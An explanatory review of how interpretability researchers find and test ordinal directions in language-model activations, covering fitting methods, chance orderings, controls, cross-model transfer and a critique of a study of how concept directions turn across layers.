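# Stability of ordinal directions across layers, prompts and model families

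## What an ordinal direction is and how one is found

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers study the numbers these layers produce and often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, a line through the space of those numbers along which texts differ in that concept. Most of this work deals with yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a sentence is true. But many concepts come in degrees. Objects can be tiny, small, big or gigantic, and medical evidence can be weak or strong. An ordinal direction is a line along which the levels of a graded concept fall in their proper order.

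Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, looked for the order of size adjectives inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. The adjectives ran from "tiny" through "little" and "small" up to "enormous" and "gigantic".

### From a word to a point in space

A model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model first assigns each token a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total of the embedding and all layer outputs so far the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In the Llama-2 models that several later studies use, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, so each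 activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

"Gigantic" therefore has an activation at every layer, and all of them except the initial embedding depend on the words before it. Researchers also differ in which tokens they use. Singh ran each adjective on its own and averaged the activations over its tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used only the last token of a place name. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied social roles from the individual to the nation, and averaged over every token of the answers a model wrote while playing each role.

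The individual coordinates of an activation mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that interacts with it, the model behaves identically. A direction is therefore defined relative to one model's coordinates, and the same list of numbers would have no particular meaning in another model.

### Order, spacing and amount

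An ordinal scale is a set of levels with a fixed order but not necessarily equal spacing. "Huge" is above "big" and "big" is above "small", but the two steps may differ in size. The ranks also do not measure amounts, so a rank of 4 does not mean twice as much as a rank of 2. Any relabelling that keeps the order describes the same scale, so 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 5, 30, 100 are equivalent. Qin and colleagues describe their five levels of social role as "ordinal, non-equidistant".

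Some evidence suggests that models store order more than spacing. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) predicts the index of an entity or relation in a text (first, second, third, fourth) from activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When the indices were replaced with 1, 3, 9, 27 and with irregular values, a linear method predicted those too. The paper concludes that the activations encode the order of the indices and not their exact values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some linear function can assign any four values, even in the wrong order, to four clusters of points in general position in a space of thousands of dimensions.

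### Three ways to obtain a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Average the activations of the words at the large end to get H, do the same at the small end to get L, and subtract:

v = H − L

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method for true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) had already applied the idea to size in *Semantic projection*. They drew a line from {small, little, tiny} to {large, big, huge} in GloVe, an earlier system that gives each word one fixed vector, and ordered animals along it. The method needs labels only for the two ends, so the positions of the words in between are predicted rather than fitted. Qin and colleagues put levels 1 and 2 at one end and levels 4 and 5 at the other, so their method predicted only the position of level 3.

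This method assumes that the two ends differ mainly in the concept of interest, but they may also differ in other ways. In *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020) subtracted mild adjectives from extreme ones ("gorgeous" minus "pretty"). The mildest word was more frequent than the most extreme one on 75% of their scales, so a direction from mild to extreme can partly reflect word frequency.

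The second recipe is a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a label from activations. Put the activations in the rows of a matrix X and the ranks in a vector y, subtract the averages from both, and choose the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

which gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

This is ridge regression. The penalty λ keeps the weights small because there are usually far more weights than words. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fit the model on all items but one, predicted the missing one, repeated this for each item, and kept the λ with the smallest errors. The method needs a rank for every training item, including the middle ones. It also reintroduces an assumption about spacing, since the targets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are equally spaced even if the scale is not.

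The third recipe uses no ranks. Average the activations within each level to get m₁, m₂ and so on, with overall mean m̄, and find the unit vector u that maximises

Σₖ (u · (mₖ − m̄))²

This is the first principal component, or PC1, the direction in which the level averages vary most. Someone still has to sort the items into levels, unless each level has only one word. The method works only if the graded concept is the largest source of variation among the averages. Because it may not be, Singh searched the top three components for the one that best matched rank. Qin and colleagues computed PC1 from 75 role averages instead of five level averages, so it could also reflect differences between roles on the same level. PC1 also has no fixed sign, since u and −u fit equally well. As *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) notes, one needs some labelled examples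 to decide which end is which, whereas a difference of means points from low to high by construction.

The three methods can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark explain why for yes-or-no probes, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose the size adjectives also vary in formality, and the formality direction is slightly aligned with the size direction. A probe trained for accuracy will tilt away from the formality direction to cancel the interference, so its weights predict size well but don't point along the direction in which size changes. The difference of means still points along that direction, as long as average formality is the same at both ends of the scale.

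### Five words with invented numbers

A direction becomes a measuring instrument through projection. The score of an activation x on a direction v is

score = (x · v) / ‖v‖

which is how far x lies along the line. Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that five words had the invented activations in the table. The difference of means, with one word at each end, is (6, 8) − (0, 0) = (6, 8), of length 10. The score of "small" is then (3 × 6 + 1 × 8) / 10 = 2.6. The other columns give the scores for regression on rank (with λ = 0, since two weights and five words need no penalty) and for PC1.

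| Word | Activation | Difference of means | Regression on rank | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| small | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| big | (2, 6) | 6.0 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| huge | (5, 3) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| gigantic | (6, 8) | 10.0 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

The Spearman correlation measures how well the scores keep the order. Rank the scores, take the difference d between each word's rank and its true rank, and compute

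ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The difference of means swaps "big" and "huge", so each is off by one rank, Σd² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. PC1 swaps the same two words and also gets 0.9. Regression gets 1.0, but it was fitted using the ranks of "big" and "huge". The spacing between scores doesn't affect ρ, so all three figures would be the same if "gigantic" had scored 500.

Cosine similarity compares the directions themselves:

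cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here the difference of means has a cosine of 0.99 with PC1 and 0.88 with the regression weights. A direction can have a lower cosine with the difference of means and still order the words well. The first coordinate alone, the direction (1, 0), has a cosine of only 0.6 with the difference of means, but it also orders the five words with a Spearman correlation of 0.9, though it makes a different mistake, swapping "small" and "big".

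In practice, estimates of the same direction agree closely in some cases and loosely in others. In Qwen3-8B, Qin and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.972 between their difference of means and PC1. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this for matched pairs of texts when the concept dominates the data. The difference of means is the average of the paired differences, and the leading component of the uncentred differences converges on the same vector as that average grows large relative to the scatter. Grand and colleagues found much looser agreement when they varied the words. They built each scale from nine lines, one for every pairing of three low words with three high ones. A single line had an average cosine of only 0.533 with the mean of the other eight. That was still well above the 0.095 between lines for different features, but different pairs of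 antonyms would have given researchers rather different directions.

Comparing directions by cosine also assumes that angles in the activation space are meaningful. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a difference of means and a set of probe weights are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If one coordinate of the activation space is stretched to twice its length, the difference of means doubles in that coordinate, while the weights of an unpenalised probe must halve there to give the same readings. PC1 may rotate towards the stretched coordinate. The same caution applies to moving a direction from one layer to another, because having the same number of coordinates at both layers does not establish that those coordinates play the same role.

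### Concepts as directions, and why degrees ask more

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. They found the phrase as early as 1976, when psychologists used it for the idea that people place numerical samples along an imaginary number line, so it was first applied to a graded feature. The strong form, that all features are directions, has counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They also distinguish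 two claims that researchers often conflate: that a linear probe can recover a feature, and that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

Much of the supporting evidence concerns features with two values. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed this out when they studied latitude and dates, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) notes that difference of means and PCA, in their usual form, do not accept graded labels. A line drawn between the averages of two values always puts them in the right order, but when a feature has five levels, a line between the averages of the lowest and highest must also order three middle levels that were not used to draw it. If the two ends are in place, the middle levels have only six possible orders, so they can still fall in the correct one by chance.

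Levels can be in the correct order along a direction without lying on a straight line. If they are spaced along a circular arc no longer than a half circle, projecting them onto the line between its ends preserves their order. On a longer arc, the ends curve back toward each other, and some middle levels score beyond them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a curve of this sort for character counts. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports others for some ordinal tasks and more tangled shapes for the rest.

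There is at least one theoretical reason to expect ordered items to lie on a line. Singh considers a model that learns only which of two neighbouring items is larger, reads the answer off a single direction, and trains under a penalty on large weights. Any part of an item's vector off that direction increases the penalty without helping the comparison, so the optimal solution puts all the items on one line in order. The proof applies to an idealised model, and no one trains a commercial model this way.

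An ordinal direction could also be an artifact of the fitting method. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah treats a feature's intensity as the length of a vector along a fixed ray. A model might then have separate rays for bigness and smallness and no size axis, but subtracting one end from the other would still produce a direction that orders the adjectives. Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more radical version of this objection to their own result. A model might have one yes-or-no feature per country and no map. A probe could add those features up, weighting each by its country's latitude, and the geography would then come entirely from the probe's training labels.

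They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would score 0.5. In the largest Llama-2 model, the score rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for countries the probe had never trained on. This is still well below 0.5, so the probe had learned something beyond country labels, though it tended to get relative positions right and absolute ones wrong. When they left out whole boroughs of New York City, the score was 0.433, close to chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later found that the New York scores are no better evidence of a map than of cues in the wording of the place names.

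The same doubt applies to the line from "tiny" to "gigantic". It may be part of how the model represents size, or the researcher's choice of words, prompt and method may have produced it by combining features that the model represents separately. Changing the layer, the wording or the model is a way to test this, since a line produced by those choices has no particular reason to persist. But a line that moves may still be part of the model's representation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that directions can drift across layers and languages.

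## What a stability test has to show

An activation space has so many dimensions that a fitted direction can put a handful of items in any order. Suppose a researcher fits one direction to the size adjectives at layer 10 of a model and another at layer 20, and each direction orders the adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". This does not by itself show that the model has a stable size axis.

### Some direction fits any order

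Take n activations x₁, …, xₙ and choose any target scores r₁, …, rₙ. A direction w reproduces the gaps between the targets if

w · (xᵢ − x₁) = rᵢ − r₁  for i = 2, …, n

These are n − 1 linear equations, with one unknown for each dimension of the space. They have a solution for any choice of targets if the n − 1 difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The n points are then called affinely independent, which requires a space of at least n − 1 dimensions. Because the targets can be chosen to match any order, each of the n! possible orders of such points has a direction that produces it.

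Finding a direction that puts five level averages at chosen spacings in 4,096 dimensions means solving four equations in 4,096 unknowns. Barring an exact coincidence, some direction therefore produces each of the 120 possible orders, including one that puts "gigantic" between "tiny" and "small". But if the five averages lie almost on a straight line, a direction can swap two neighbours only by amplifying their small deviations from the line. This takes large weights, which a ridge penalty discourages. Comparing how easily a probe fits the right order and wrong ones is therefore informative, even though a good fit to the right order alone is not.

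Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the orders available in fewer dimensions. He imagined an art judge who ranks n paintings by a weighted average of d numerical attributes, and worked out how many rankings the judge can reach by changing the weights. Writing Q(n, d) for that number, he proved that

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1)

The second term arises because the new painting can tie with any of the n old ones, and each such tie cuts Q(n, d − 1) of the existing regions of weights in two. Five points have 2 possible orders in one dimension, 20 in two, 72 in three and all 120 in four. These counts assume that no three points lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. Otherwise, the arrangement of the points affects which orders are available but not how many. In a plane, for example, no weighting can rank a point first or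 last if it lies inside a triangle formed by three others. If a researcher first reduces the activations to two principal components, only 20 of the 120 orders are available, so finding the right one means a little more than it would with four components, which allow all 120.

A difference of means has no weights to tune, but it still favours the labels that produced it, because the average of the high group always scores above the average of the low group. To measure this effect, Qin and colleagues shuffled the levels of their 75 social roles 20,000 times, keeping 15 roles on each level, and rebuilt the direction after each shuffle. In Qwen3-8B, 13% of the shuffles gave a rank correlation at least as high as the real one, which was 0.947. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7% did. When they kept the real direction and shuffled only the labels, none of the 20,000 shuffles matched the real correlation.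 The first comparison is fairer, because the second ignores the real labels' influence on the direction. Level 3, which they left out when building the direction, gives better evidence. Only 2% of the rebuilt shuffles in Qwen, and 0.5% in Llama, placed it as clearly between the two groups as the real labels did.

### Short scales often pass by luck

A held-out level is one whose items are not used to fit the direction. If the direction is unrelated to the scale, all k! orders of k held-out levels are equally likely, so the chance of getting the right order is 1 in k!. That is 1 in 2 for two levels, 1 in 6 for the three middle levels of a five-level scale, 1 in 24 for four levels and 1 in 5,040 for seven. A test based on order alone therefore needs at least four held-out levels to beat the usual standard of 1 in 20. Also requiring the middle levels to fall between the two ends makes the test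 somewhat harder to pass.

With PC1, all five levels count as predictions, but the order may run in either direction, so the chance of getting them in order at random is 2 in 120. If the researcher picks the best of the top three components, that chance can rise to 6 in 120, or one in 20.

Searching over layers makes a chance success more likely. If the layers of a 32-layer model were independent, the probability that at least one would put three held-out levels in the right order by luck would be 1 − (5/6)³², or 99.7%. The true probability is lower because the layers all add to the same residual stream, so they are not independent. This dependence also makes 20 consecutive layers with the right order much weaker evidence than 20 independent successes.

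### Refitting, transferring and comparing orders

Reports of a stable direction may be based on quite different tests. A refit test fits a new direction at each layer, prompt or model and checks whether each one recovers the order. Success on the items used for fitting means very little, for the reasons above. Success on held-out items shows that each setting has some direction for the scale, but these directions may be unrelated. Qin and colleagues' finding that the levels stay in order across most layers is a refit result, because they computed a new difference of means at every layer.

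A transfer test applies one fixed direction, without refitting, to activations from another setting. Because the test doesn't use the new setting's labels to choose the direction, fitting cannot have created the order found there. Success is therefore stronger evidence than a successful refit, but failure is ambiguous. The concept may not be represented in the new setting, or it may be represented along a different direction. In Qwen3-8B, for example, Qin and colleagues computed one direction from the role prompt and another from the model's answers. Both order the roles well, but their cosine is only 0.16. Running both tests helps to distinguish these cases, because if transfer fails and a refit still orders held-out items, the concept is probably still represented, but along a different direction.

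Order agreement compares scores instead of vectors. Score the same items with two directions and take the Spearman correlation between the two lists. The directions can even belong to different models, because the scores are ordinary numbers. However, much of the agreement may be automatic. If each direction has a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the true ranks, their correlation with each other must be at least

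0.95² − (1 − 0.95²) = 0.805

whatever else they measure. Agreement among items on the same level is more telling, because the shared ranks contribute nothing to it. Even that may come from something other than the scale. Two models trained on similar text could both give common words lower scores than rare ones.

### Moving a direction to another model

A direction from a Llama model usually can't be applied to a Gemma model at all, because their activations have different numbers of coordinates. Having the same number would not solve the problem. The observation by Elhage and colleagues that a rotated model behaves identically takes only a little algebra to check, which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Part of each layer multiplies the activation x by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by W_out before adding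 it to the residual stream. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Replace x with Qx, W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. Then

(W_inQᵀ)(Qx) = W_in x

so the nonlinear function receives the same input as before, and the layer's output comes out rotated in the same way as x. Many models also divide each activation by its length between layers, and *QuaRot* (2024), a method that uses such rotations to run models with 4-bit numbers, points out that rotation leaves the length alone. An older kind of normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so engineers have to rewrite those models slightly before rotating them.

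Two copies of a model can produce identical text while the size direction is w in one and Qw in the other, where Q is a rotation. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and Qw is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, the same as for two unrelated directions. A low cosine between raw vectors from two models is therefore no evidence that the models represent size differently.

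Comparing models requires a map between their spaces. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran the same neutral sentences through models A and B and used ridge regression to find a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A difference of means is a displacement between activations, so it travels forward through the map and becomes M(H − L). A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score, and it travels differently. To use A's probe w in B, first estimate A's activation from B's with a matrix N fitted in the opposite direction, and then take the score. Apart from a constant, the result is

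w · (N h_B) = (Nᵀw) · h_B

so the probe's weights become Nᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and sentiment. They measured the probability that a positive example scores above a negative one, where chance is 0.5. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred differences of means kept less of their steering effect in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds set in advance. Both concepts have only two values, so these results do not show whether the middle levels of a scale would stay in order after such a transfer.

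The texts used to fit the map also matter. An unregularized linear map fitted on fewer texts than the source has dimensions can reproduce every target activation exactly. If the scale's own items are among those texts, the fit alone can produce their order in the target model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) avoids this by fitting a rotation on one set of concepts and testing it on others that share no word stems with them. As a control, it fits a rotation to shuffled pairs of concepts. Some features transfer better than others. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that transferred vectors could steer a model into answering in some languages but not in others.

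### How order survives a rotation

Within one model, the direction for a scale may turn between layers or prompts. Some simple algebra shows why a fixed direction can keep working anyway. Suppose that an item at position s on the scale has the activation

x = s·u + noise

where u is a vector of length 1 and the noise has the same spread in every direction. Score it with another vector of length 1, w, which a researcher fitted elsewhere:

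w · x = s(w · u) + noise

Here w · u is the cosine between the two directions. Averaging over many items at each level shrinks the noise and leaves s(w · u), so the averages keep their order if the cosine is positive, however small, and reverse if it is negative.

Single items fare worse, because rotation shrinks the signal and leaves the noise as it was. Let the signal have k times the spread of the noise, let c be the cosine, and average m items at a time. The correlation between score and position is

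kc / √(k²c² + 1/m)

The table gives the result for a signal three times the noise.

| Cosine between w and u | Correlation, single items | Correlation, averages of 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | >0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | >0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

At a cosine of 0.2, a chart of level averages would look almost perfect even though a single item's score would poorly predict its level. Rotations of roughly this size are realistic, since *Geometric Evolution Maps* measured a mean cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions before and after the layers that assemble it. A transfer test must therefore also report the correlation across single items, because level averages alone can hardly reveal rotation.

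With unlimited averaging, half of all directions would order the levels correctly, because half have a positive cosine with u. A researcher can check for this by scoring the same averages with random directions. If a large share of those also produce the right order, the order comes from the levels lying along a straight line and not from the particular direction.

Levels in real activations can fall out of order more easily than this formula implies, because they may also differ in formality or word length, and averaging doesn't remove such differences. As the cosine falls, the gaps between levels along w shrink, until a difference in formality is enough to swap two neighbouring levels.

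### Shifts and curves

A new prompt template may add roughly the same vector t to every activation. Every score then shifts by the same amount, w · t, so the order doesn't change. Suppose five levels score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a classifier calls everything above 3.5 "large". If the new template adds 2 to each score, the classifier calls four levels large instead of two. A yes-or-no detector can therefore fail under a new template even when the direction still orders the levels correctly. Ranking items from both templates together can also put them in the wrong order, because a level-2 item under the new template scores 4, while a level-3 item under the old one scores 3.

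Curved arrangements tolerate much less rotation than straight ones. For example, five levels spaced equally around a half circle of radius 1 score −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1 when projected onto the diameter, which is the right order. If the direction rotates by 30 degrees within the plane of the circle, its cosine with the diameter is still 0.87, but the scores become −0.87, −0.26, 0.50, 0.97 and 0.87, and the top two levels swap places. Levels on a straight line would keep their order even at a cosine of 0.2. If the direction instead rotates out of the plane, the scores of the curved levels shrink but stay in order. The cosine alone therefore cannot predict whether a curved scale will stay in order.

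### Controls and what they rule out

Shuffling the labels and refitting shows how much order the fitting method can produce by itself. But a plain shuffle gives different labels to different occurrences of the same word, so a probe can't use one of its easiest shortcuts, recognising the word and recalling its label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for this shortcut, using probes that predict parts of speech from ELmo, a 2018 language model. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

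A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a gap (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random tags, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorised less, but 71.2% on random tags still reflects a lot of memorisation.

Ranking ELMo's first two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer. A refit test that ranks layers by accuracy could therefore be measuring how easily a probe recognises words in each layer.

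For a graded scale, the equivalent control assigns each adjective the same random rank in every sentence. If sentences with the same adjective appear in both the training and test data, a probe may do well on these random ranks too, by memorizing each adjective's rank. Holding out whole adjectives prevents this, because the probe can't predict random ranks for words it hasn't seen.

Researchers can adapt the shuffle to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from earlier in the chain, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position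 and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis score higher than this control. A similar test for an ordinal direction could shuffle the ranks only within each prompt template or topic.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural because they assign tags at random. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must have a single tag throughout the control, and the best solution is pure memorisation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This is a problem for scales such as the strength of clinical evidence. He also describes a baseline that trains the same probe on a randomised version of the model. Studies using this baseline found that probes can extract a good deal of information even from random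 features.

A more basic limit of control tasks is that a probe that tracks word frequency instead of intensity would also be selective, since frequency isn't random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still recommends control tasks, takes high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the target property. Holding out levels doesn't rule out a frequency probe either. If mild adjectives are common and extreme ones rare, those in between probably have middling frequencies, and a frequency direction would put them in the right place.

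A lexical baseline addresses this by predicting the ranks from the text alone, using word frequency, word length or the output of a separate text encoder. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy can be explained without assuming that the model represents the scale. The comparison is only informative if the baseline is strong. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models to predict how much each model prefers one task to another, and compared them with a probe on an 8-billion-parameter text encoder. Both models' probes predicted preferences better than the encoder's did. In Gemma-3-27B, an instruction to play an evil character reversed the probe's relative scores for harmful and harmless tasks, while the encoder's scores kept their order. The encoder's scores did reverse under some other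 instructions, such as one to lie, so the encoder was able to respond to changes in the prompt.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the direction. Belinkov describes experiments in which removing a property from a model's activations didn't necessarily reduce the model's performance much, even when a probe had recovered the property well. In other experiments, a probe recovered properties that didn't help with the task the model had learned.

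Steering is a more direct test of whether a model uses a direction. It adds the direction to the activations and measures what changes in the output. Steering needs its own control, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb a model. Gilg and colleagues added random directions of the same size and found no effect on the model's choices. Sadeghi and Becker instead scaled each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

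A steering test can fail because the researcher used the wrong kind of direction, even if the model uses the concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from a probe adjusted for the scatter within each class to the plain difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for probing. The best direction for steering also varied with the layer and the texts, so stable scores and stable steering need separate tests. With an ordinal direction, the output should also pass through the levels in order as the steering gets stronger. If it jumps from one extreme to the other, the direction may control only a yes-or-no feature.

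## How far directions turn with depth, wording and further training

A fixed direction can keep the levels of a scale in order even after the model's own direction has turned a long way, as long as the cosine between the two stays positive. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, James Henry tracked 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models from eight families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

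### Turning between layers

The concepts include formality, certainty, sarcasm, urgency and the severity of a threat. Language models wrote about 250 pairs of passages for each concept. One passage in each pair expresses the concept strongly, and the other covers the same topic without it. Henry took the activation of each passage's last token and computed a separate difference of means at every layer.

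To decide where to compare these directions, Henry first measured how well each layer separates the two kinds of passage:

S = ‖m₊ − m₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

S is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical scatter of passages around them. It rises and falls with depth. Henry cut the curve at the low points between its peaks, which divides the whole model into segments with one peak each. A concept had 2.21 segments per model on average. The entry-to-exit cosine is the cosine between the direction at a segment's first layer and the direction at its last.

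Across the 493 combinations of concept and model, this cosine averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%.

Some of this apparent turning is estimation error. In seven of the models, Henry split the pairs in half, computed a direction from each half at the same layer, and found an average cosine of 0.970 between the two. The cosine between layers would be roughly this high if the direction did not turn. However, Henry measured it at the layers with the best separation, where estimates are least noisy. Estimates at the first layer of a segment are probably noisier, so the gap between 0.970 and 0.285 somewhat overstates the turning, though noise alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

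Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had a split-half cosine of only 0.760. A companion analysis that *Geometric Evolution Maps* cites models the agreement between two estimates from n pairs each as

cos(n) = 1 / (1 + c/n)

This form follows if each estimate is the true difference plus independent noise whose squared length is proportional to 1/n. The constant c was about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for a GPT-2 model. Adjective scales often have only a few words at each end. If the formula holds for samples that small, two directions estimated from ten pairs each would have a cosine of 0.75 in the GPT-2 model and 0.17 in Gemma-2-2B, even if the underlying direction had not moved. A study that reports turning therefore needs a split-half check at its own sample size.

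The entry-to-exit cosine also depends on where the segments are cut, because directions can turn further over a longer segment (the correlation between segment length and cosine is −0.53). The largest turn between neighbouring layers is almost unrelated to segment length. The cosine for that turn averaged 0.62, so directions can turn sharply within one layer.

Mean entry-to-exit cosines varied both between and within model families. They ranged from 0.236 to 0.280 across Meta's five OPT models and from 0.326 to 0.489 across the five Qwen2.5 models. Within the GPT-2 family, the smallest model averaged 0.103 and GPT-2-large averaged 0.325. Some of these differences could come from how the procedure divided each model into segments.

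### Two limits for graded concepts

Certainty, urgency and formality come in degrees, but Henry's passages cover only two levels of each. The results therefore can't show whether a moderately urgent passage stays between a calm one and a desperate one as the direction turns.

The two values also mean different things for different concepts. When people checked a sample of the pairs, most passages meant to lack a concept did lack it, but many of those for moral valence, causation and deception expressed the opposite. The moral direction therefore runs from bad to good, while the urgency direction runs from no urgency to high urgency. Someone building an ordinal scale has to choose between these designs, because "not good" and "bad" are different levels.

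Henry reports every cosine as an absolute value, which is the more serious limit. A direction that reversed completely between two layers would have an absolute cosine of 1 and count as perfectly stable, but a fixed direction used at both layers would rank "gigantic" at the bottom and "tiny" at the top in one of them.

The sign of the cosine between layers carries information, though Henry drops it on the grounds that it depends only on which passages a researcher labels positive. That is true of a single direction, but the comparison uses the same labels at both layers, so swapping them flips both vectors and leaves the sign of their cosine unchanged. The earlier direction would order level averages correctly at the later layer if the underlying cosine were +0.285, but backwards if it were −0.285. Henry has published the activations, so anyone could recompute the signed cosines.

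### Whether a direction settles

The first version of the survey, from May 2026, described directions that turn while a concept is forming and then stay stable through the rest of the model. The second version, from August, supports the much weaker claim that turning slows at the end of a segment but doesn't stop. It compares the direction at the last layer of each segment with the direction one layer later. Of the 1,091 segments, 493 end at the model's final layer, so the calculation compares that layer with itself and returns exactly 1. In the other 598, the mean cosine was 0.828, and about half were above 0.85. Using one minus the cosine as the measure, directions turned by an average of 0.172 in that one layer, compared with 0.295 per layer inside segments. Henry didn't measure how much of the direction survives to the output.

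Henry also tested whether it is better to wait until a segment has ended before extracting a direction. The test removes a direction u from each activation h,

h′ = h − (h · u)u

and measures how well the final layer still separates the two kinds of passage. The better direction is the one whose removal leaves less separation. Directions removed just after their segments ended beat directions removed at the peaks of separation in 341 of 493 cases, or 69.2%.

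But the layer after a segment is nearly always deeper than the segment's peak, and a later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the difference. Henry therefore compared each of these layers with another at a similar depth, chosen without regard to whether the direction had settled. The layers after segments won 263 of 493 comparisons (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The control is imperfect because nothing comes after a model's final layer, so in 453 of the 493 cases at least one comparison layer had to come from inside a segment. In the other 40 cases, the layers after segments won only 16 times. Depth seems to explain most of the original advantage.

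Removing the directions reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. This suggests the directions matter for separation, but it is a weak comparison because a random direction in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any particular concept.

An earlier form of the depth control had seemed to confirm that settling matters, but it removed directions at several layers in one condition and at only one in the other. Version 2 withdraws that conclusion along with the claim of stability through the remaining depth. It also withdraws these claims:

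- Waiting until after a segment helps models with one type of attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) more than models with another.
- The benefit of waiting has a size threshold at around 400 to 500 million parameters.
- OPT models turn less than other families. They turn slightly more than average.
- Gemma-2 encodes concepts with unusual geometric precision. The data were too few to estimate its directions reliably.
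- How much a concept turns is unrelated to how deep in the model it finishes forming. Across the 17 concepts, those that turn more tend to finish deeper.
- The method is better than principal component analysis, a comparison that Henry had not yet run.

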